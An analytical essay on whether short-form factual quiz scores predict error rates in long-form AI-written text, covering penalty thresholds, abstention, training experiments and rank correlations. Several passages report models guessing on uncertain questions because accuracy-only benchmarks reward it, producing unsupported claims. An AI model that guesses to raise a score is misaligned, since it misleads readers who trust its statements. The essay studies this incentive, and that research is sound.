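With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. In the invented example, A has higher accuracy than B, but B scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.57 points. With a penalty of 1, B scores 25 and A scores 10.

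Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. The argument is that developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, and end up with models that always behave as if they were taking an exam. The survey shows that there is an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing the incentive has caused. Developers also don't always follow it, since some GPT-5 models declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions.

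In the later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add an experiment. They ran SimpleQA on four models in February 2026, first with the questions alone and then with a line in each question explaining the scoring. The table gives the results in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Bare questions: accuracy | Bare questions: correct minus wrong | Accuracy when told that errors cost nothing |
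|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 46 |

When given only the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last by accuracy but second if a point is deducted for each wrong answer. When instructed to make its best guess, it nearly catches up with GPT-5 and Grok 4. Most of its 12-point deficit therefore came from guessing less often. Gemini 3 Pro is first in every column because its lead is too large for differences in guessing to change its rank.

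Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. It reduced wrong answers for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. A developer who judged the remedy by accuracy would reject it. When the question included the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero.

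Stating the rule didn't make the models decline often enough, however. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no remedy, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Models are evidently poor at distinguishing their guesses from their other answers, even when guessing is penalized.

#### What guessing does to a quiz ranking

The same researchers reran SimpleQA on o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Given only the questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. With an added instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to attempt about 62 more questions per 100 and get about 6 more right, so roughly one in eleven of its extra guesses was correct (own calculation). Guesses about better-known subjects may be right more often.

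At that success rate, a model that guesses on 60 more questions out of 100 than a rival would gain only five or six points. Guessing can therefore change the order of models with similar accuracy, but a 30-point gap must mostly reflect knowledge. In the invented example, where guesses succeed one time in five, lucky guesses account for about 9 points of A's 20-point lead.

Guessing changes the share of wrong answers about ten times as much as the share of right ones. GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when it was free to guess. An accuracy ranking therefore reflects models' knowledge fairly well but gives almost no information about their errors. That lack of information about errors explains more of the ranking's failure to predict claim error rates than lucky guesses do. If two models tie on accuracy, the one that declined far more questions probably knows more.

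#### Where the argument stops short of long text

The argument about incentives concerns single answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to a biography by counting it as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, but add that it would be natural to count the falsehoods. The 2026 version sets aside responses with several claims. Under the one-falsehood rule, B's biography would pass only if both its guesses were right, which happens 4% of the time, and A's would practically never pass. Both models would fail nearly every time, even though A makes five times as many errors per claim as B.

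The same reasoning extends to the usual long-form scores (own derivation). Suppose a text has *S* supported claims out of *N*, and the model adds one more claim that has probability *p* of being supported. Expected precision becomes (*S* + *p*) / (*N* + 1), which is higher than before only if *p* exceeds the current precision, *S* / *N*. While recall is below its cap, F1 at *K* simplifies to 2*S* / (*N* + *K*), and the extra claim raises expected F1 if *p* is more than half the current F1. Once recall reaches the cap, *p* must again exceed the current precision.

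| Score | When adding a guess pays | Threshold for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz accuracy | Always | 0% |
| F1 at 50 | *p* exceeds half the current F1 | 39% |
| Precision | *p* exceeds current precision | 95% |

Guessing with a 20% chance of being right raises B's quiz accuracy but lowers both its long-form scores. Training for quiz accuracy would therefore encourage guesses that training for precision would discourage. The algebra can't show whether a model that learned to guess on short questions also guesses when writing biographies.

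### Four candidate causes

If a model's willingness to guess carries over from quizzes to essays, a model that gives few wrong answers in a quiz should also leave out what it doesn't know in an essay. Quiz error rates would then predict long-form errors better than quiz accuracy. The HalluLens results weakly support this, but individual models don't fit the pattern. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer more of the HalluLens quiz questions than any other model, yet still made many unsupported claims in long text. o3 made fewer quiz errors than GPT-4o but far more errors in biographies.

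A buyer also can't infer how readily a model declines to answer from the type of model. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did, and suggested that reasoning might help them recognise gaps in their knowledge. But their successors, o3 and o4-mini, almost never declined.

#### Safe or obscure details

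A second possible explanation is that models differ in which details they include. A model is usually right about someone's nationality and profession, but more likely to be wrong about the title of their dissertation. Kalai and colleagues help explain why by proving a result about arbitrary facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. A model fresh from its initial training on text should get wrong at least about the share of these facts that appeared only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, so the bound doesn't hold for finished chatbots. But it indicates that a model needs to avoid arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts to keep its error rate low. It is free to leave them out of an essay, unlike in a quiz, where the questions are set.

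A model can also make a claim safer by keeping the fact but stating it less precisely, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) tested a system that makes claims vaguer when they are more specific than the evidence justifies. On LongFact prompts, the share of unsupported claims fell from 7.7% to about 1.4%, while the number of claims fell by only 5%, from 11,705 to 11,085. A short-form quiz would usually count the vaguer answer as a failure to answer, so it doesn't reward this skill.

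Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, separated what a model considers from what it states in its answer. They used web searches to grade each step of a model's reasoning, then had GPT-5 rewrite the answers using only the reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the average share of supported claims rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained only material from the original reasoning or answer. The selection relied on search results that the model didn't have, so the 12-point gain is an optimistic estimate of what a model could achieve by choosing its own claims more carefully.

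Models trained on these examples learned to do some of the selection themselves. Three Qwen models wrote answers that were 56% to 63% shorter, but their reasoning before the answer shrank by only 3% to 13%. The reasoning still covered most of the same material, much of which no longer appeared in the answers.

A model can also improve its claim error rate by adding true but irrelevant statements. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long responses from the systems they compared. Removing claims that a model judged irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general factual requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the removals they reviewed.

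If the choice of details explains the reversals, the reversals should shrink when every model has to cover the same facts at the same level of detail, because no model could then gain by picking easier material.

#### Length and density

Longer texts may have higher error rates because a model runs out of facts it recalls reliably and adds less reliable ones. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, biography precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If claims per word stayed constant, about 10.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were unsupported, nearly twice the rate in the first 100 (own calculation). Still, making the text five times as long raised the overall error rate by only 4 points, so a similar difference in length could explain the 20-point gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking only if o3's additional claims were much less reliable than GPT-4o's.

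The relationship also differs between models. *Beyond Precision* (2026) compared the number of claims in each answer with the number of facts in a reference set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers and had higher recall and lower precision, but the other models showed no such trade-off.

Texts of the same length can contain different numbers of claims. In 200 words, one model may make 40 claims while another makes 15 and fills the rest with general praise. If length explains the gap in unsupported claims, the gap should narrow when models make the same number of claims, which a word limit might not ensure.

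Longer answers may be a result of guessing. Luo and colleagues took reasoning steps that their model had labelled unreliable and changed some of the labels to reliable. The more labels they changed, the longer the final answers became, and changing labels from reliable to unreliable made the answers shorter. A model that overestimates its own knowledge will therefore tend to both guess more and write more, so it is hard to tell from published scores whether guessing or length caused its unsupported claims.

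#### Errors that appear only in long text

The formula assumes that a model never gets a known fact wrong. In practice, a model might give a chemist's birth year correctly when that is the only question and then attach the year to the chemist's brother in a biography. An early mistake might also lead to later ones that fit it. Let *s* be the share of known claims that come out wrong in long text. The claim error rate becomes

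(*g*(1 − *q*) + *ks*) / (*k* + *g*)

If 2% of B's known claims went wrong in this way, its error rate would rise from 4.6% to 6.5%. B would have to get 19% of them wrong to reach A's 22.9% (own calculation). A gap that large would be easy to find by turning the false claims into short questions and putting them to the model. If the model usually answers a question correctly, the long format caused the error, but if it usually gives the same wrong answer or declines, the claim was a guess.

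Quiz scores can't measure errors that spread from earlier mistakes in the same text, even when the publisher counts abstentions carefully. Zhao and colleagues found that this spreading was weak and short-lived in GPT-4o's biographies, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of unsupported claims, at least for that model.

### When the rankings should agree

There is good reason to expect the two rankings to match, because a model that knows more has more true things to write and fewer gaps to fill. If A and B each made 20 guesses, A's claim error rate would be 22.9% and B's 30.2%. If both had to write exactly 70 claims, B would need 37 guesses, which would raise its rate to 42.3%. In both cases, A's broader knowledge would let it lead the quiz and write the more reliable biography.

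The share of unlearned facts that a model guesses at is a better measure of how readily it guesses than either case provides. Suppose a complete biography would contain 100 facts. A has learned 50 of them and guesses at 20 of the other 50, or 40%. B has learned 33 and guesses at 2 of the other 67, or 3%. The next table gives both models' claim error rates for different shares, with *q* still at 0.2.

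| Share of gaps filled with guesses | A (knows 50) | B (knows 33) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| 40% | 22.9% | 35.9% |

In every row, the model with more knowledge makes fewer errors per claim. The original example reverses this order because it compares A in the bottom row with B in the top row.

The formula also shows how much extra guessing a lead in knowledge can absorb. A keeps the lower claim error rate as long as

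(A's share of gaps filled) / (B's share) < (A's known / unknown facts) / (B's known / unknown facts)

Here the right-hand side is (50/50) / (33/67), or about 2. A can therefore guess at up to about twice B's rate and still write the more reliable text, but in the example its rate was about 13 times B's. The limit would rise to 81 if A knew 90 of the 100 facts and B only 10, and fall to about 1.2 if A knew 50 and B 45 (own calculations).

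The two rankings should therefore agree when a list runs from very weak models to very strong ones, or when its models share a training method that makes them about equally likely to guess. Models with similar ranks differ little in factual knowledge, so a slight difference in how often they guess can determine which one writes more false claims. If developers increase both models' knowledge and their tendency to guess, the two rankings could even be reversed.

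Evidence from related models mostly suggests that short-form and long-form rankings agree. OpenAI found that its smaller models answered fewer SimpleQA questions correctly, probably because they know less. Smaller models also did worse on HalluHard's long answers. *MAD-Fact* (2025) found that larger and newer models were generally more factual on LongFact prompts. The Mistral and Claude 3 pairs in HalluLens are exceptions.

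Recall should also follow knowledge more closely than precision does by this arithmetic, which fits the order of the correlations in HalluLens. Precision and recall were nearly unrelated in BeQu, which suggests that models with similar knowledge differ greatly in caution.

For the two rankings to agree, the quiz and the long prompts must also draw on the same kind of knowledge. In *MAD-Fact*, the Chinese model QwQ-32B ranked ninth for precision on the English LongFact prompts but was among the three most factual models on a Chinese long-form test. These two rankings use different scores, so they aren't strictly comparable. But a model can have few gaps in its knowledge of one subject or language and many in another, and a quiz on the first won't show how often it guesses in the second.

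## Controlled experiments on answer format and on training

Published rankings compare models that differ in knowledge, caution and writing style, and the short and long tests usually cover different facts. Experiments can hold some of these things constant. In some, researchers ask a model for the same facts in both short and long answers. In others, they train a single model in several ways and give each version both kinds of test.

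### The same facts, asked alone and together

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, built a test called SLAQ from 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them popular and half obscure. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five questions with one short answer each and one long question asking for the same five facts. For the article on the Punic Wars, one short question is "When did the First Punic War occur?", and the long question asks for a discussion of the wars that covers all five points. The team checked every question by hand and found errors in about 2% of them.

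Sixteen open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered the 3,000 short questions one at a time and then the 600 long ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the answers with the reference and marked each fact correct or incorrect. Facts missing from a long answer counted as incorrect. SLAQ therefore measures accuracy in both formats, and a model can't improve its long-form score by choosing easier facts or omitting uncertain ones.

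Fourteen of the 16 models did better on the isolated questions. The other two, which were the smallest, did badly in both formats. Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in each format. For nearly every model, the two answers were either both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts.

Much of that agreement would be expected by chance. If accuracy in the two formats were unrelated, a model with 50% accuracy in both would still match on half of the facts, and a model with 25% accuracy would match on about 63%, mostly because both answers would be wrong. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude from the uniform match rates that consistency doesn't improve with scale. The most accurate model's match rate, though, is 46% to 56% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 27% to 41% for the least accurate (own calculation, assuming that both match rates fall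 in the usual range).

#### Whether the order of the models survives

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues plot the 16 pairs of accuracies in a chart but don't list the values, so the exact rank correlation can't be calculated. Their other results still limit how much the order can have changed.

Let *S* be a model's accuracy on the isolated questions and *L* its accuracy in the long answers. The paper gives each model a signed score equal to the share of facts it got right in both formats minus the share it got wrong in both. This equals *S* + *L* − 1. The scores run from −0.51 to −0.01, so the average of *S* and *L* runs from 24.5% for the weakest model to 49.5% for the strongest. The gap between *S* and *L* can't exceed the share of facts the model got right in only one format, which is about 27% at most.

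Each model has an average of its short-form and long-form accuracy, and a gap between the two. Two models change places only if their averages differ by less than half the difference between their gaps. Suppose model A gets 46% right on standalone questions and 44% in long answers, while model B gets 50% and 30%. Their averages are 45% and 40%, which differ by 5 points. Their gaps are 2 and 20 points, and half the difference is 9 points, so the order reverses, with B ahead on standalone questions and A ahead in long answers.

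For the 14 models that did better on isolated questions, the gaps must lie between 0 and about 27 points. Any two of these models whose averages differ by more than 13.5 points must rank in the same order in both formats (own calculation). For example, a model that averages 49% must outscore one that averages 35% in both. If the gaps range only from 5 to 15 points, which seems more realistic, the order could change only between models whose averages are within 5 points of each other.

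So when every model has to cover the same facts, a long format can reorder models of similar ability but can't put a weak model ahead of a much stronger one. The format alone would be unlikely to produce Claude 3 Haiku's jump from 10th place in quiz accuracy to 2nd in precision in HalluLens. The choice of claims and the scoring of abstentions seem likelier causes of the big reversals. The evidence is indirect because SLAQ tested only small models, none of which were involved in those reversals.

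#### How much a model loses in a long answer

SLAQ also provides evidence about errors that appear only in long text. If a model averages 40% accuracy and its short and long answers match on 75% of the facts, then between 31% and 48% of the facts it got right when asked about them alone were wrong or missing in the long answer (own calculation). The share depends on how many of the mismatches were facts the model got right only in the short format.

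Some of this loss comes from grading errors. Gemini, the grader, agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the facts in the long ones. If its errors in the two formats are independent, about 12% of facts would look mismatched even for a perfectly consistent model, which is around half of the observed mismatch. Correcting for this lowers the loss to roughly 21% to 35% (own calculation).

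That percentage is still large. In the invented example of two biographers, the cautious model B would have to get 19% of its known claims wrong to match the guesser's error rate. But the two percentages aren't equivalent, because SLAQ counts an omission as a failure, and leaving a fact out of a biography doesn't add an error.

Accuracy in the long answers also fell with the order of the requests, from 51% for the first fact in the prompt to 30% for the fifth. Min and colleagues saw a similar decline within biographies, where the models chose the facts themselves. In SLAQ, the question writer may have put the easier facts first, which would produce a decline even if length had no effect.

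Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the chance that the next was correct rose to 57%, from a baseline of 30%. After three mistakes in a row, the chance fell to 24%, from 45%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take this to mean that a correct answer or an error makes another of the same kind more likely. But a model that has given four correct facts about the Punic Wars is probably accurate on that subject in general, and would be likely to get the fifth right in any format.

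The team also examined four small Qwen models by switching off one component at a time. When a model got a fact right in both formats, the sets of components it relied on in each were more similar than when it got the fact right in only one. A simple classifier using these similarities could tell the two groups of facts apart about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that small models sometimes retrieve a fact differently in a long answer, but it doesn't show which models do so most.

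*UNCLE* (2025) also pairs short and long questions that have reference answers, but it was designed to study how models express uncertainty. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues note that it analyses the two formats separately, so it doesn't test whether a model that gets a fact right in a short answer also gets it right in a longer text.

### One model, several kinds of training

Unlike SLAQ, which fixes the claims a model must make, training experiments let the model select its claims and change how it selects them. Retraining a model requires access to its weights, so these studies also use small open models.

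Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, mainly with a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with higher rewards. Another model compares each answer with web documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" therefore gets a reward of 1, but a penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages the trained model from giving that answer to every prompt.

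For comparison, the team trained other versions on the same prompts with different methods, one of which rewarded overall quality as rated by a language model. Each version then wrote biographies and took PopQA, a short-form test, once with permission to say "I don't know" and once with an instruction to make its best guess. The table shows the results for the model with 8 billion parameters, in percent. The claim error rate counts all unsupported claims as errors.

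| Training | PopQA: accuracy when guessing | PopQA: error per question | Biographies: claim error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| Imitating its own most factual answers | 20.4 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Comparing its more and less factual answers | 18.6 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Reward for overall quality | 19.2 | 68.8 | 80.4 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 19.6 | 43.6 | 51.7 |
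| All-or-nothing factual reward | 20.6 | 26.8 | 45.8 |

When told to guess, the six versions of the model had quiz accuracies within two points of each other, but their claim error rates in biographies ranged from 46% to 80%. Quiz accuracy measured this way could not have revealed the difference, because training had changed which claims the model included while barely changing its knowledge.

Error per question tracks the biography error rate much better than accuracy does. Across the six versions, the rank correlations are 0.83 for error per question and 0.37 for accuracy. For the smaller Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, they are 0.49 and −0.03 (own calculations, 6 versions each). Six versions of one model are not independent, and the two best versions produce most of the agreement. Still, the results show that a model can become more cautious in short and long answers at the same time.

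The reward for overall quality had the opposite effect. At both model sizes, it lowered error per question on PopQA and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, but raised the claim error rate on both long-form tests. For the larger model, the error rate fell by 2.4 points on PopQA and rose by 4.2 points on biographies. The changes are small, but this pattern held in all eight comparisons. The model that rated quality rewarded detail more than accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

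The smaller model, too, improved only in long text. Training it to prefer its more factual answers lowered its biography error rate from 81.9% to 73.4%, but its error rate on the PopQA quiz rose slightly, from 82.2% to 82.6%. A developer who checked only PopQA would have seen no reason to keep this method.

The all-or-nothing reward also made the larger model's biographies much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore dropped about 16 claims per biography, nearly all of them wrong. This resembles the invented case in which a model keeps its known claims and cuts its guesses.

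#### Training on both formats at once

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used separate rewards for short and long answers. A correct short answer scored 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing had a higher expected score than refusing only if the model had more than a 10% chance of being right. A long answer scored 1 point if reference documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for bad formatting and lack of detail.

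The researchers trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B in two ways. One method graded only the final answer, and the other also graded a summary of the reasoning that led to it. The long-form tests used 100 prompts each from FActScore and LongFact, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims with web search. The table gives percentages, except for the number of claims per answer.

| Version | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: error per question | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: error per question | Biographies: claim error rate (claims) | LongFact: claim error rate (claims) |
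|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 36.5 | 61.5 | 1.9 | 51.1 | 80.9 (19.7) | 15.3 (23.3) |
| MiMo-7B, answer graded | 43.3 | 26.9 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 67.3 (9.6) | 9.5 (15.9) |
| MiMo-7B, summary graded | 45.9 | 27.9 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 72.8 (11.3) | 8.8 (15.9) |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 33.7 | 65.9 | 2.7 | 70.6 | 71.3 (16.6) | 10.1 (22.6) |
| Qwen3-4B, answer graded | 41.2 | 18.8 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 47.8 (5.2) | 3.8 (11.2) |
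| Qwen3-4B, summary graded | 45.4 | 28.9 | 1.8 | 13.0 | 24.3 (8.0) | 2.7 (14.7) |

Every trained version made fewer errors in both formats and wrote fewer claims. Whether a quiz would have predicted the improvement depends on which quiz and which score are used. TriviaQA accuracy rose by 7 to 12 points, as did accuracy in long text, but SimpleQA accuracy stayed about the same for MiMo and fell for Qwen. A ranking by SimpleQA accuracy would put the untrained Qwen first of the six, even though 71% of the claims in its biographies were wrong.

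SimpleQA is far too hard for models of this size, so their accuracy on it depends on one or two questions in a hundred. Their error rates vary much more, because the untrained models guessed at most of the questions they couldn't answer. Across the six versions, the rank correlation with claim accuracy in biographies is −0.64 for SimpleQA accuracy and 0.66 for error per question, ranked from lowest to highest (own calculations). These are again versions of only two models, so the contrast matters more than the exact values.

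Some of the long-form improvement comes from the trained models declining to answer. Human checkers found that the Qwen models declined about 30% of the biography prompts and the MiMo models about 20%.

Shorter answers also left out some true information. On LongFact, where most claims were right before training, the versions with graded summaries made about two fewer wrong claims per answer and five or six fewer correct ones (own calculation). On the biographies, MiMo's correct claims fell less, from 3.8 to 3.1. Qwen's rose from 4.8 to 6.1 with graded summaries but fell to 2.7 when only its answers were graded. Such a large difference between two similar training runs, measured on 100 prompts, is a reason not to rely on any single figure in the table.

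Wang and colleagues conclude that the caution their models learned from short questions carried over to long answers. But the models were also trained with a long-form reward, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the short questions. Showing that the caution carries over would require a model trained only on short questions.

One of their side experiments suggests that a model's caution may not carry over even between two wordings of the same question. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed the instruction from the test questions, the model stopped refusing altogether, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Such instructions are common in quizzes but rare in ordinary essay requests, so a low error rate on a quiz may partly reflect the wording of its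 prompt.

MiMo's results on TriviaQA also show that caution and knowledge can change at different times during training. In the first 40 steps, its error rate fell steeply while its accuracy hardly moved. Its accuracy began to climb only after the error rate had levelled off.

#### Why the answers get shorter

The all-or-nothing reward explains much of the shortening. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. Adding those ten claims lowers the reward by 0.24 points on average, while Wang and colleagues' model could gain at most 0.2 points from adding detail, so even fairly safe claims are not worth including (own calculation).

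Wang and colleagues tried to counter this by rewarding the model for making as many claims as the original model did. The answers grew longer late in training, but they were less accurate on all three long-form tests than answers trained with the other rewards.

A reward for precision, by contrast, favors adding any claim that is more likely to be right than the average claim already in the answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used such a reward to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model's precision across six long-form tests started at 45%, so at that point a claim with a 60% chance of being right would have been worth adding. The training also rewarded answers that a language model rated above the original model's.

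After training, precision averaged 68.1%. The number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and the number of unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8. The total number of claims fell by only about 13% (own calculation). A version trained with a large extra reward for detail wrote about 61 claims per answer, a third more than the original model, and had a precision of 67%, so better precision doesn't require shorter answers.

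However, some of these extra claims were of little use. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. A judge preferred the very detailed version's answers to the original model's only 45.7% of the time. The study tested only long answers, so it can't show whether the same training would have raised or lowered a quiz score.

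### Training models to reason

Most reasoning models learn from mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer. Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with its ordinary model, V3, shows how such training can affect scores on short-form and long-form factual tests. Both models have 671 billion parameters. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, gave them short questions, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gave them long prompts. The results are in percent, except for the last column.

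| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: accuracy | Six long-form tests: precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 23.8 | 76.8 | 55.0 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.5 | 79.0 | 44.7 | 27.0 |

R1 did better than V3 on both quizzes but worse on all six long-form tests, where its precision was 7 to 13 points lower. It also made fewer supported claims, so it did not gain coverage in exchange for the lower precision. This reversal is clearer than the one between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, whose quiz accuracies were nearly equal, and it involves a much larger model than the other experiments did. The comparison is not fully controlled, because two teams ran the tests with different graders and R1's training started from an earlier stage of V3 than the finished chatbot.

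On the same long-form tests, average precision showed a similar drop, from 51.4% for Qwen2.5 32B to 38.3% for QwQ 32B, a reasoning model of the same size. In biographies, QwQ made roughly 69 claims per answer, compared with 38 for Qwen2.5, but the number of supported claims rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 (own calculation from the published averages). R1's biographies contained about as many claims as V3's, around 60, but fewer were supported. Longer answers can therefore explain much of QwQ's drop in precision but not R1's.

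Training for reasoning doesn't always raise quiz accuracy. Yao and colleagues found that accuracy rose in all four models trained first on worked examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Accuracy mostly fell in models trained with only one of these steps. MiMo-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.4% to 15.5% after reinforcement learning alone, and average accuracy over the two quizzes fell for all five models trained only on worked examples.

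Despite the title of their paper, Yao and colleagues measured accuracy and did not count wrong answers separately from refusals. Some of R1's gain may come from guessing more often, which would also fit its lower precision in long text.

Reasoning does not necessarily make long texts less accurate. The version of Llama that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained also reasons before it answers, and its writing had higher factual precision than that of the model it came from. R1, like most early reasoning models, was trained mainly on problems with checkable answers. The contrast suggests that what the training rewards matters more than whether the model reasons first.

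### Training a model to label its own reasoning

Luo and colleagues trained models to label their reasoning steps and base their answers on the reliable ones. This more than halved the length of the Qwen models' answers. Five long-form tests measured the effect on precision and on recall at K, both in percent.

| Model | Precision: before | Precision: after | Recall: before | Recall: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
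| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 64.1 | 75.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 72.5 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 79.0 |

Precision rose by 8 to 11 points for all four models. The three Qwen models lost some recall, but the largest lost only about one point, so its shorter answers must have kept most of the supported claims that counted towards the target. Llama improved in both precision and recall. It had no reasoning step of its own before the experiment, and learning to reason may explain part of its improvement.

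Luo and colleagues report that the trained models also did better than the comparison models on PopQA and GPQA. So short and long answers improved together, as they did with the factual rewards, even though all the training prompts called for long answers. This is better evidence of a link between the formats than Wang and colleagues' experiment, because no short-form reward was involved. However, it shows gains on short answers after training on long ones, and a buyer who looks at a quiz ranking needs to infer long-form accuracy from short-form results.

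Training Qwen3-8B to decline whole questions sharply lowered its precision, to 32.5%, and its recall, to 32.1%. The low precision probably results from counting each refused prompt as zero. The drop in recall is a real loss to readers, because a model that refuses a prompt also leaves out facts it could have stated correctly.

Luo and colleagues also reran the all-or-nothing reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues and got much weaker results. On Qwen3-8B, average precision rose by only 2.4 points, and precision in biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. In the original study, the same kind of training had raised biography precision from 23.8% to 54.2%. The reruns used a different grader, and differences in the training setup may also have contributed. The strong agreement between quiz errors and biography errors in the original study therefore depends on training runs whose results Luo and colleagues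 could not match. However, a similar reward from Wang and colleagues did lower errors in both formats.

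## How far long-form tests agree with one another

Long-form results can depend on the grader and the prompts as well as the model. If two long-form tests rank the same models differently, no short-form test can match both rankings, so a weak correlation between a short-form test and a long-form test doesn't prove that answer length is the cause. The fair standard for a short-form test is how well one long-form test predicts another.

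### Sixteen models on six kinds of text

In the broadest comparison, from 2024, Song and colleagues gave 16 models 50 prompts for each of six writing tasks and graded the answers with VeriScore. Four of the tasks were responding to LongFact prompts, writing biographies, continuing paragraphs from recent non-fiction books, and answering requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The other two used questions from the Reddit forums Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5) and AskHistorians. The models ranged from Google's tiny Gemma 2B to GPT-4o, and all are now far behind the leading models.

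The next table gives the rank correlation between each pair of tasks when the models are ranked by precision (own calculations, 16 models).

| | Biographies | ELI5 | AskHistorians | Books | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Biographies | | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| ELI5 | | | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| AskHistorians | | | | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Books | | | | | 0.66 |

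The two Reddit forums agree most, and LongFact and ShareGPT agree least. The median of the 15 correlations is 0.66. In HalluLens, precision on the long-form test, LongWiki, had a correlation of 0.49 with quiz accuracy and 0.62 with the quiz's error rate on attempted questions. The typical correlation between two long-form tests is therefore only slightly higher than the stronger of those two quiz correlations, although the models differ between the studies.

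The tasks agree more closely on F1 at K, the score Song and colleagues used for their ranking. Correlations between pairs of tasks range from 0.51 for biographies and ShareGPT to 0.95 for the two forums, with a median of 0.77 (own calculations). The agreement is probably closer because F1 also rewards length, and a model that gives long answers on one task tends to do so on the others.

Song and colleagues' F1 scores agree fairly well between biographies and ELI5, a long-form question-answering task. In 100 of the 120 possible pairs of models, the same model did better on both (own calculation). Their warning that a model's score on one task need not carry over to another applies better to precision. Claude 3 Sonnet's biographies were far more precise than those of Vicuna 7B, a small open model (44% against 26%), but Vicuna was slightly ahead on ELI5 (60% against 59%) and AskHistorians (43%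 against 40%).

Part of the difference between tasks comes from the kind of claim they produce. In a sample that Song and colleagues examined, claims averaged 7 words in biographies and 12 in ELI5 answers. An explanation often links several facts, as in the claim that medieval travellers and crusaders depended on established infrastructure for clean water. Search results have to support every part of such a claim, so it is more likely to go unconfirmed even if it is true.

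Much of the agreement in the table comes from very weak models, which did badly on nearly everything. Without the six models that have 7 billion parameters or fewer, the median correlation falls from 0.66 to 0.14, and correlations for individual pairs of tests range from −0.45 to 0.62. The correlation between LongFact and biographies falls from 0.81 to 0.24 (own calculations, 10 models).

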